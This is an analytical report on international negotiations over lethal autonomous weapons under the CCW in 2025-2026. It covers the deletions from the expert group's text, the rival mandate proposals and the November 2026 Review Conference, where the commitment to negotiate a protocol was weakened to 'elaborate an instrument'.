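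The general requirement also changed, from "human judgement and control" in the December text to "control and human judgement" in the adopted elements, so the word "human" now applies only to judgement. Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach it to both. Britain defended the new order by arguing that people exercise judgement, while states put measures of control in place around their systems. Italy noted that the adopted text allows control to be direct or indirect. A government could reasonably argue that a geographical limit written into the software months before an attack is indirect control, but it would still need to show where people had exercised judgement.

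Another compromise concerns which law the control should uphold. Human Rights Watch had welcomed a general reference to international law because it would include human rights law. Turkey wanted the reference limited to humanitarian law. The adopted phrase is "international law applicable in armed conflict", which lets each side argue that its own view is right.

The December text asked states to evaluate systems before deployment, using realistic simulations, and to train users, so that they understood what the weapon could do and what effects to expect. On 3 September In den Bosch softened this. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that states should instead ensure that the system *can* be understood. The change shifts the duty from making sure that soldiers understand the weapon to making sure that the machine and its manual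 are good enough to be understood. France said afterwards that the experts still had to work out the technical side of tests and evaluations.

The drafts dealt with unintended bias in the system, for example when its training data lead it to mistake one group of people or vehicles for another, and with automation bias, which is users' tendency to trust the machine's output too readily. Under the December text, states were to prevent and mitigate both as far as possible. Norway said the final report kept bias mitigation. Mexico had wanted firmer language on it.

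Responsibility was the easiest subject. The report affirms that states and people remain accountable and cannot transfer that accountability to a machine, a principle the group had already accepted in 2019. The December text had gone further, saying that states "must" have effective ways to investigate incidents that may involve violations. On 3 September, In den Bosch revised the closing paragraphs to allow for differences in national obligations, and cut one of them back to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs.

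### What the experts cut

| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and human judgement as a general requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restraint on making, acquiring or transferring unlawful systems | Yes | Yes | Deleted on 3 September |
| No major change to mission parameters without a person | Yes | Yes | No |
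| Legal review after a system is modified | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability, in those words | No | Yes | No |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit to military objectives "by nature" | "Military objects" only | No | No |
| Ban on systems that target people | No | No | No |

The first loss in the table is the most serious. Paragraph 32 of the July draft would have prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires. This was the closest the text came to banning unpredictable weapons. Brazil said that without this rule, the report failed to recognize an existing duty.

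The 1977 protocol prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be *limited* as the law requires. It does not use the word "anticipated", so a cautious government lawyer could say that the July sentence went beyond existing law. The reply is that an attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians before attacking, which is impossible without some means of anticipating it. The reply seems stronger, but it relies on reading two rules together, and some states will accept a restatement of a rule only in the rule's own words.

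Such disagreements often ended in deletion, as happened with the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. Under the December text, states "shall" refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language. The alternative, "should", risked weakening duties that states already have. He removed the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted this, and Armenia had wanted the text to address the risk that such weapons would be diverted to other users.

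The other cuts seem to have come later. When In den Bosch introduced his draft on the Thursday morning, he did not mention dropping the ban on unpredictable effects, and Armenia still thanked him for the safeguards on reliability. Switzerland called the draft the minimum it needed, and Brazil said that wholesale deletion or further dilution would be "untenable". On the Friday, both joined the consensus on a text with further cuts. The following week, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name the delegations.

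Brazil also said that every earlier version had referred to reliability, predictability and traceability. The June text did, but the December text used none of those words. It called only for users to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects and understand its limitations. The September report therefore dropped stronger terms that treaty supporters had secured only briefly.

The cut to the language on modified systems may matter more than it appears to. The December text called for a new review of changes that significantly affect how a system finds and attacks targets. Software changes much more often than a gun or a missile does, and an update can alter what a weapon recognizes as a target. A review completed before the first deployment may be largely out of date a year later.

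### What the United States and Russia said

Neither country told the preparatory meeting that it had asked for a particular cut. Both gave general reasons, which were rather different.

On 3 September the United States said that the text handled the prohibitions and the overall approach well, and that the remaining problem was how it described the law. The text had to state existing legal principles correctly and make clear where it went beyond them. States had also joined different treaties, so a duty that bound one might not bind another.

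Turkey, which is not a party to the 1977 protocol, refused to accept a paragraph on legal reviews that borrowed the language of the protocol's Article 36. It also objected to a shift from "should" to "must" and asked for a clause stating that the elements create no new obligations. In den Bosch answered that the group was not writing a binding instrument. Reuters had already reported in March that the states were discussing a non-binding text (Le Poidevin, 2026).

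The demand for accuracy, though fair, only partly explains the deletions. The experts could have kept the disputed sentences as recommendations, as they did elsewhere, but other states considered some of those sentences existing law and would not accept their being reduced to advice. Deleting them was the only option that committed neither side, and it also suited governments that wanted fewer limits.

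The United States told the preparatory meeting that the group had run out of time to settle how existing rules apply to these weapons and when modified systems need a review. It wanted to continue work on both. Russia, by contrast, saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction or prohibition, and thought the weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that people must control them, but said each state should decide how. If Russia holds to this position, more time will not restore the missing provisions.

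### Weapons that target people

Two of the provisions that the ICRC cares about most were already missing from the draft in July, before the last week of talks. One would have confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The other would have banned autonomous weapons that target people.

The limit to objectives by nature was in the text in March 2025, when Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed it as an attempt to deal with anti-personnel systems. People are not objects, so a weapon restricted to certain objects could not lawfully target them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, cites the December text as one of the versions that contained the limit. By December, however, the wording had been shortened to "military objects", without "by nature",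 and the July draft dropped the restriction entirely.

The two missing words matter because civilian objects can temporarily become lawful targets. The ICRC's example is a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A person who chose the bus as a target in the morning might notice the change, but a munition programmed to recognize the bus might still attack it. The risk of a mistake is much lower with a tank, which remains a military object all day.

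The case for a ban on targeting people starts from a similar difficulty. A fighter who surrenders or is wounded becomes protected at once, but a sensor may not register the change. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Clearing the area of civilians would not remove this risk, because fighters would still be wounded or surrender there.

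The ICRC also argues that police and security forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It adds that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might get the weapons too. Both arguments also apply to many small arms. The argument about surrender is more specific to autonomous weapons and harder to answer. A defender of the weapons would have to show that machines can recognize surrender about as well as soldiers can, or that soldiers are so bad at it that machines do better.

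The ICRC's proposed clause would prohibit the development and use of systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. On 31 August Sri Lanka asked for an unconditional ban on systems that target people, and the Holy See asked for one that would also cover weapons likely to kill civilians incidentally. Stop Killer Robots told the same meeting that reports of battlefield use and testing were increasing, including reports of systems that could detect and kill people by themselves.

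Neither of the ICRC's additions got into the report. At the preparatory meeting, the ICRC said that the report and the group's other work were a sufficient basis for starting treaty negotiations, and it listed the ban on targeting people among the issues that states should settle during them. It used the phrase "missed opportunity" only for the report's failure to turn general principles into specific operational guidance.

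## Rival proposals for the next mandate, October and November 2026

The experts finished in September 2026 and recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how their group should continue. Governments then had ten weeks to argue about what the group should write next, how quickly, and whether the result should be legally binding.

Treaty supporters worried at first that nothing would change. At a preparatory meeting the following week, delegates discussed a paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore on the options, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript. One option was to let the group continue under its existing mandate. Brazil said it could not accept that. Panama suggested that if states chose that option, the group should meet for no more than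 five days. The ICRC's delegate said repeatedly that the old mandate was finished.

### Three detailed proposals

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the first proposal. By mid-October, Løvold reported, they had jointly proposed an expert group that would negotiate a protocol over three sessions in 2027 and give a draft to that year's annual meeting. They left specific prohibitions out of the mandate and asked negotiators to build on the elements. According to 日本時事新聞, they wanted states to settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations, without holding another round of discussion first.

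On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, released a draft mandate of his own. He also proposed a protocol but gave the negotiators until 2028, as Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported. A committee chair has to look for terms that everyone can accept, so it helped treaty supporters that Schialer started from the product they wanted and relaxed only the timetable. (The conference later kept his deadline but not his protocol.)

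The United States submitted its paper on 4 November. It proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text, with a report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Draft protocol | 2027 annual meeting | 25, all in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year, 30 in total |
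| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year, 30 by the end of 2029 |

The plans differ more in their deadlines than in the number of meeting days. The experts would have 25 days of meetings to produce a draft under the seven-state plan and 30 under each of the others. They had already spent 30 days on the elements. The American plan mostly adds time between meetings. Some of that time is useful, because diplomats have to consult military lawyers and engineers at home, but it is hard to see why they would need three years for work that the seven states thought possible in one.

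The American plan also doesn't fit well with what the United States had said in September. It told the preparatory meeting that developing an instrument would require more detailed legal and technical work than before, "almost certainly a multi-year mandate with more annual sessions", and perhaps specialist subgroups. In November it asked for the same ten days a year as before, which states could divide into more sessions without gaining any time. Cost may have been a factor, since the United States had also told the September meeting that paying for the CCW should not be "the burden of a few".

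The Non-Aligned Movement also submitted a paper, in which it called for states to urgently pursue a legally binding instrument under the convention, according to 日本時事新聞. The paper did not reflect every member's position. India did not ask for a binding instrument in its own September statement, and Belarus voted in October against even calling for negotiations.

### The case for a non-binding text

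In its paper, the United States gave two practical reasons for preferring a non-binding text, according to 日本時事新聞. Governments could apply it without waiting for ratification and could revise it as technology and military practice changed. The United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

The point about speed is correct, but the proposed timetable weakens it. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it. The most recent one, adopted in November 2003, took effect in November 2006. At that pace, a protocol would take effect in late 2030 under the seven-state plan and in late 2031 under Schialer's. The American text would be ready at the end of 2029, one or two years earlier. If the United States had offered a non-binding text by 2028, it would have been three years ahead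 of Schialer's protocol, and the argument would have been much stronger.

Ease of revision is a better argument. An amended protocol binds only the states that accept the amendment. The landmine protocol was amended in 1996, for example, and some states are still bound only by the original version. Rules on software testing could go out of date several times while governments ratified a change.

Some rules would not become outdated that quickly, though. A requirement that users be able to deactivate a weapon, for example, does not depend on a particular kind of software. Switzerland told the preparatory meeting that it was open to combining legally and politically binding elements, and Norway wanted a mandate that allowed for prohibitions, regulations and guidelines together. The 2003 protocol is a precedent, with binding articles and a technical annex of voluntary good practice. A similar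 combination would address most of the American concern about revision, as long as negotiators kept the technical detail in the voluntary part.

The claim that nobody has shown a need for new limits puts the burden of proof on treaty supporters. They can point out that after the experts' last session, the United States itself said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply. If government lawyers still disagree about that after ten years, armies are probably not all applying the same rules. But this shows a need for clarification, which a non-binding text could provide. To justify new limits, treaty supporters have to identify something harmful that existing law permits. Their best example is weapons that select people as targets, because the law does not ban them as such and the risk to wounded or surrendering fighters is easy to explain.

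The United States has been making the argument about civilian harm for years. In *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a 2018 paper for the experts, it observed that civilian casualties do not necessarily mean that anyone has broken the law. If a commander may lawfully accept some civilian deaths, a more accurate weapon could save people whom stricter compliance with the law would not.

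This is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but hardly any government proposes that. Under the two-tier approach, a system that reduced civilian deaths could stay in use, subject to limits on where and how long it operates. The argument is stronger against a ban on targeting people, which would also rule out a future system that proved better than soldiers at recognizing surrender. Changing a protocol to allow such a system would be slow.

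A non-binding text also needs signatures, which may be hard to get. In February 2026 China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a joint declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI. The declaration covered military AI in general, so a government might refuse it and still accept guidelines on autonomous weapons. But the refusals suggest that the main military powers object to more than being legally bound. If they would not sign voluntary guidelines either, treaty supporters would be giving up binding rules for little in return.

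Singapore made perhaps the best case for waiting. It told the preparatory meeting that many would consider a legally binding instrument the "gold standard" and that it shared the aspiration, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. It was open to a mandate for more detailed legal, operational and technical work. Unlike the American argument, Singapore's is about timing. It would lose its force if the large producers became willing to join, but Singapore did not say what should happen if they never did.

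### The case for a protocol

Treaty supporters wanted legal certainty above all. Austria warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law. New Zealand said a binding instrument would set common obligations and provide a durable framework. The benefit is clearest for countries that fight together. If two allies share a network of sensors and launchers but disagree on what human control requires, one may be unable to strike a target that the other has identified.

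A binding rule can still be unclear, however. The experts reached consensus on "control and human judgement" partly because governments could read the phrase in different ways, and putting it in a protocol would not make it more precise. An officer might learn more from a detailed guideline. Treaty supporters would get the certainty they wanted only if they also got more specific wording, which the same reluctant states could block.

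The argument from accountability is stronger. A state that breaks a protocol wrongs the other parties, who can demand that it stop, and its own courts and military lawyers may also have a rule to enforce. Other governments can only complain if it ignores a guideline. But violations of a protocol would be hard to detect. Even if it provided for inspections, inspectors who examined a drone might not be able to tell whether a pilot or the software had chosen its last target. A protocol would therefore work best in states whose armed forces already take legal advice seriously. That would still be useful, because these states also buy and export weapons.

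*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), describes Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds that are helping to make automated warfare normal. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for binding rules "before it is too late". Türk wanted to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

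The rapid spread of these weapons supports arguments both for and against negotiating binding rules now. India told the preparatory meeting that the experts needed more time because the technology was still evolving and the rules should keep pace with it. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that negotiations on binding rules could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", according to CIGI. A treaty written around today's drones might indeed fit the next generation badly. But each year more armies buy the weapons and train with them, which makes it harder to persuade them to accept limits. Neither India nor Horowitz addressed this problem with delay in these remarks.

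Stop Killer Robots thought states could negotiate a protocol in one year. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments, argued that the elements gave negotiators a starting text. Løvold reported that the group later called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months and dismissed the American request for five years. Her remark appears in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

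Those two treaties are poor comparisons for the CCW because states negotiated both in forums where a single objection could not stop them, and largely without the countries with the largest stocks of the weapons concerned. The protocol on explosive remnants of war is a better guide. After a year of preliminary discussion, the experts received a mandate to negotiate in December 2002, and states adopted the protocol in November 2003. This timeline suggests that the seven-state plan was feasible if the main military powers wanted a protocol, that Schialer's plan left extra time for disagreement, and that the American plan allowed far more time than necessary.

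Treaty supporters were also right to doubt that further expert discussion would resolve the open questions. In a paper for the 2025 annual meeting, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) had already argued, on behalf of a larger group, that states should address any remaining questions by negotiating an instrument. Austria repeated the point in September 2026, after a few delegations removed paragraphs at the last minute. Some of those paragraphs were lost because governments disagreed over whether the text restated law or gave advice. Another mandate that left the status of the text open would cause the same problem.

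### Russia, Israel, China and India

On the morning the conference opened, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), said both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. Kommersant's Russian summary of that report, *Reuters* (2026), said Russia had not published an official position. But Russia had made its view fairly clear at the preparatory meeting.

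Russia said it wanted a new mandate for the expert group, which "should remain a forum for discussions". A day earlier, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session, it had complained that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", to justify restrictions on weapons. It offered to continue discussing "separate questions" about autonomous weapons. Unlike Russia, the United States proposed that the experts produce a written text.

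Israel said it was ready to continue "constructive discussion" and stressed that the experts' report did not prejudge the nature of what they had agreed. It gave no argument of its own against a treaty at that session, although Reuters, as summarized by Kommersant, counted it among the military powers that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient.

China's position is less clear. At the opening session it said it favoured new rules for new and emerging technologies, and the next day it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention. It asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone but did not say in either statement whether the rules should be binding. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a protocol during the conference, yet China had abstained on the October call for negotiations. The statements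 and the abstention are consistent with a government that does not object to a treaty in principle and is willing to let others decide whether there will be one.

India wanted the group to "continue deliberations in a structured and systematic manner" and to have enough time to do so. It also wanted governments to use the group to compare how they apply the elements and the eleven guiding principles at home. It warned against stigmatizing new technology or obstructing legitimate research, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". India's position on pace was close to the American one, but India did not rule out an instrument and asked that talks on one take everyone's concerns into account.

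All four said this work belonged in the CCW. Russia thought taking it elsewhere would be counterproductive, and India objected to parallel sets of rules. Their preference for the CCW gave treaty supporters some leverage. Just Security's *Expert backgrounder*, published before the experts' last session, predicted that without progress towards new rules, states that wanted a treaty would probably look for another route, and the group would end or lose many of its participants. A government that wanted to keep the talks where it had a veto therefore had a reason to offer some kind of mandate.

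### Britain, France and Germany

According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported after the conference that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted a new binding law and called for a non-binding agreement instead. The report groups together countries that had said rather different things before the conference.

France told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate "could be a mandate for negotiations of a future instrument", but said that views differed and that France would work for something everyone could accept. Germany spoke of deepening work on a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be legally binding. Both countries joined a call by 50 states on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

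A state can want negotiations without wanting a treaty, because an "instrument" can be either a treaty or a political text. This is the simplest way to reconcile the October call with the November reports. France and Germany probably supported negotiations sincerely and would have settled for a political text, as they had with the guiding principles in 2019. Løvold, who wrote about the one-year plan for a draft protocol when it appeared, names only the seven states as its sponsors, and neither France nor Germany is among them. The summary of the Guardian's article instead attributes the plan to the group of 50. If that is right, France and Germany changed their position much more sharply.

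Britain was more reserved and did not join the October call. A year earlier it had stayed silent when France and Germany joined Brazil's statement in favour of negotiating on the rolling text, which Article 36 criticised in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. In September 2026 it asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" and preserve the experts' consensus, and avoided the word "negotiate". The British public may be keener. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, in which 94 per cent of the Britons questioned favoured a treaty controlling AI weapons. But that proposition is easy to agree with, and the result gives ministers little indication of which weapons people would give up.

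Japan had stated its preference earlier and more explicitly. In 2024 it told the UN that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions, according to 日本時事新聞. In September 2026 it asked for rules that could win consensus.

### The committee vote of 29 October

While Schialer was consulting delegations in Geneva, the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York adopted a resolution calling on the CCW's members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold names the five countries that voted against as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

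The wording was firmer than that of the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution, which mentioned only "future negotiations" and passed by 164 votes to 6. Asking for negotiations outright therefore lost almost no support, and it gained little because nearly every government willing to vote for such a text was already doing so.

The United States voted against the committee's text, although the text did not specify a binding instrument, and six days later it proposed a non-binding one. Its objection in New York may therefore have been to the word "negotiations" as much as to the instrument itself. In September it had spoken of "the elaboration of an instrument", which is very close to what the conference adopted in November.

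### Why the counts of support differ

Campaigners, diplomats and journalists used at least five figures for the number of states on the treaty side. They are counts of different things.

| Number of states | What a state had to do to be counted | Did it have to want a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| 76, often given as "over 70" | Say it was ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text | No |
| 98 | Support a protocol at the November conference, or be open to one | No |
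| About 100 | Want binding rules, according to press reports | Yes |
| 130 | Express support for a binding instrument at some point | Yes |
| 163 | Vote for the committee's call on 29 October | No |

The figure of 76 comes from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The organisation, which monitors for Stop Killer Robots, counted 46 states by the end of 2025, another 26 at the March 2026 session and 4 more at the last session. Of the 76, 70 are parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties. Some had not explicitly endorsed a legal instrument. The states had also backed versions of the text from before the final cuts, so the count does not show that all 76 were equally satisfied with what the experts adopted. Several said afterwards that the weakened text was enough to start from.

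The tally of 98 is higher partly because states only had to be open to a protocol, so a government that preferred guidelines but would not block a protocol could be counted. Press reports gave similar figures ("around 100" and, in the Guardian, "more than 100") but described those states as wanting or pushing for binding rules. If reporters were rounding the same tally, they overstated some states' commitment.

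The figure of 130 exceeds the CCW's membership, so it must include countries that are not parties and had no say in the November decision. It is also cumulative. Since its monitoring began, Automated Decision Research has added each state that expresses general support for a binding instrument, so some of the statements may come from earlier governments. The figure is still the most relevant of the five for judging whether the world's states want a treaty, but it is less useful for predicting what they will do in a particular negotiation.

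The October vote drew support from the most states because it was open to all 193 UN members and required the least of them. Governments could vote yes because they wanted guidelines or because they did not want to be seen opposing talks. Sixteen members did not vote.

Counts of opponents vary for the same reason. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told Newsweek that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument (Edwards). That is more than twice the number that voted no in New York. Opposition is also more common among the states that speak most often. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 most frequent speakers at the experts' March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not, and 5 had not declared a position.

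## The conference week, 16 to 21 November 2026

The week's first argument was about when the European Union could speak. Julien Thöni, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, opened the Review Conference on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The states parties never adopted an agenda or confirmed their rules of procedure, and they did much of the week's work in closed meetings. In the last of these, overnight from Friday to Saturday, the draft mandate lost its commitment to a protocol.

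### Russia and the observers

The EU is only an observer at the CCW, although all 27 of its members are states parties. It has attended since the first Review Conference in 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia complained that the EU was abusing its status to "politicise the discussion".

Russia had made its demands the week before, at the annual meetings of the CCW's protocols on explosive remnants of war and on mines. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that Russia held up both meetings, on 12 and 13 November. It would accept an agenda only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any state party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot had to stop. Both meetings ended without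 agendas.

Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany objected that the conditions would let one delegation take over the president's powers. Britain said that moving observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". Panama also objected, as did the United States, though it was about to oppose these governments over the treaty.

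Hearing observers after states is common at UN meetings, and the EU could probably have accepted it. The power to end the observers' slot was more serious, because a complaint about one EU remark on Ukraine would also have silenced the ICRC and any campaign group still waiting to speak. Russia would have gained little, since any of the 27 EU member states could have made the same remark in its own name.

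Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny. Delay suited Russia, which wanted no negotiations, but its grievance was probably also genuine. It had made similar demands when there was no new mandate on autonomous weapons to block, both at the two meetings the week before and at the annual meeting of November 2024. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reports that Russia agreed to confirm the rules that year only if the meeting restricted observers.

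The rules that Russia would not confirm date from the Fifth Review Conference in 2016, and the United Nations programme for September's preparatory meeting had listed them for confirmation. States normally complete this step in moments.

### Why the talks went off camera

If delegations cannot adopt an agenda, the chair can still invite them to talk informally, as CCW chairs have done repeatedly. In March 2022, after two days of deadlock over Russian objections, the Brazilian chair of the expert group moved its session to an informal format. Stop Killer Robots complained that this ended the recording and live streaming of the discussions. The chair supported the campaign's request to keep the stream on, but Russia blocked that too. The 2023 annual meeting was entirely informal, and states negotiated its outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high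 contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*.

Reuters reported in *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026) that Russia's objections to the rules forced the Review Conference to cancel some formal meetings in November 2026, and the talks moved off camera.

On Tuesday Pakistan said the conference faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". On Wednesday Brazil said that autonomous weapons were already in use and that states were "late in developing these norms and rules". By midweek Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had documented the size of the majority. The one-year timetable that seven states had proposed in October now had about a dozen supporters. The United States said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons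 in their meetings that week, but it remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

Because of the procedural dispute, the conference also did not carry out its usual review of the convention and its protocols, and the next is not due until 2031. Annual meetings can take up some of the same subjects, but closed and hurried talks tend to leave little time for anything except the main dispute. In 2023, for example, the informal meeting produced a mandate on autonomous weapons but nothing on incendiary weapons.

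The talks also excluded several states that have not joined the convention and would usually attend as observers. On the final day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the conference chair in protest, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian report. Egypt could not have blocked a decision in Geneva, but it had told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October that negotiations should finish "within a fixed, determined timeframe", as Løvold reported.

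The decisive meetings were closed, so no public transcript shows who objected to which word. The fullest account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published on the Saturday evening in his newsletter for Lex International. Løvold favours a treaty and qualifies some of what he heard with "reportedly", so his account needs checking against other evidence where it exists.

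### From a protocol to an instrument

The conference started from Elmer Schialer's draft mandate for a protocol by 2028. Schialer and Thöni had been consulting Geneva missions about it privately since 28 October.

| Time | Wording on the table | What treaty supporters gave up | Who reportedly wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a draft protocol | – | – |
| Thursday evening | The same, in square brackets, with weaker alternatives | Nothing yet | The United States and Russia |
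| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | A clear aim of making new rules | Not reported |
| Friday night | A "protocol" | Nothing obvious | Not reported |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | The certainty of a protocol | A concession to Russia and the United States |
| Later still | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption | A concession to Russia and the United States |
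| About 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise of binding rules | A concession to Russia and the United States |
| About 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions | Russia |

**Thursday.** By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's draft were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that somebody has not accepted. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". "Consider and formulate" came from the 2023 mandate, so accepting it would have given the experts much the same task they had just finished. Another sentence, heavily qualified, suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where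 necessary".

Løvold blames the United States and Russia for gradually weakening the draft but does not say which of them asked for which change. Brackets show a chair which passages are disputed, but they are not concessions in themselves, since the original words are still there. By Thursday evening, all the important passages were disputed.

The next draft, shown on a screen in a closed meeting on Friday afternoon, proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". This kept both the commitment to negotiate and the binding form, but in exchange the content was weaker. The protocol would "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law, "articulate measures" to strengthen its implementation, and develop further rules only "where appropriate". A government that saw no need for new rules could argue that they were never appropriate. That argument would have ruled out, for instance, the ICRC's proposed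 ban on weapons that target people.

Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. The CCW is a framework treaty that leaves the details to its protocols, and a framework protocol might likewise have bound its parties to very little at first. Treaty supporters might still have done well to accept one, since even a protocol with few obligations is law and states can amend it later. But a framework protocol also required Russia to accept negotiations, and the Russian head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to any.

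Delegates suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator uses constraints at home, real or invented, to win concessions abroad. This is gossip that outsiders can't test. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that wants to avoid a commitment can send its delegation no instructions. Russia's public position, that the experts should only hold discussions, was consistent with either explanation.

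The word "framework" was dropped on Friday night. Løvold counts this among the "major concessions" by treaty supporters, which is odd, because a plain protocol is clearer than a framework protocol and no weaker. It may have been a concession if other wording changed at the same time, but he does not mention any such changes.

The next change set treaty supporters back because "the presumption of a protocol" turned a required result into a default that states could abandon. The mixture of binding and non-binding provisions mattered little to them, since the 2003 protocol has the same mixture. The following draft removed the presumption too, but it still described an instrument containing binding elements, which would have to be at least partly a treaty.

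The draft that delegates saw at around two in the morning dropped the last mention of binding rules. Løvold says that by this point the text was no longer a mandate to negotiate a treaty. He is right, because the experts could have fulfilled it completely by producing a political declaration.

Treaty supporters still wanted the verb "negotiate", which they had failed to get into any earlier mandate, and the phrase "including prohibitions and restrictions". The phrase meant that the experts should follow the two-tier approach. It also suggested legal force, because a voluntary guideline can hardly prohibit a weapon. It should have been uncontroversial in this forum, since the existing convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

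Russia reportedly objected to the verb "negotiate" and to the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By about 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone. The new verb had the advantage that Russia and the United States had already accepted it in the 2021 mandate.

Treaty supporters held on to the word "protocol" through four days of the conference, then gave it up within a few hours. The deadline put more pressure on them than on Russia. If the conference had ended without any mandate, the expert group would have had no further task, and the governments that wanted rules would have lost more than Russia, which was content with none. Russia had some reason to avoid a complete collapse, because it wanted the subject to stay in the CCW, but it evidently judged that the majority would give way first.

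### How well the account holds up

The last step is the best documented, because Thöni confirmed the change of verb in The New Indian Express. Diplomats also told Reuters that negotiators had spent hours overnight arguing over a handful of words, and both reports fit Løvold's sequence. The intermediate phrases, the times of the drafts and the Russian delegation's lack of instructions rest on Løvold's account. It is plausible, and specific enough that a delegate who was in the room could easily contradict it, but it is not an official record.

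Thöni attributed the objection to "some countries" without naming them, while Løvold names only Russia as holding out against the two o'clock draft. Both accounts can be true because a delegation that dislikes a draft has no need to object when it knows Russia will. Russia's isolation at that point therefore does not prove that everyone else was ready to negotiate.

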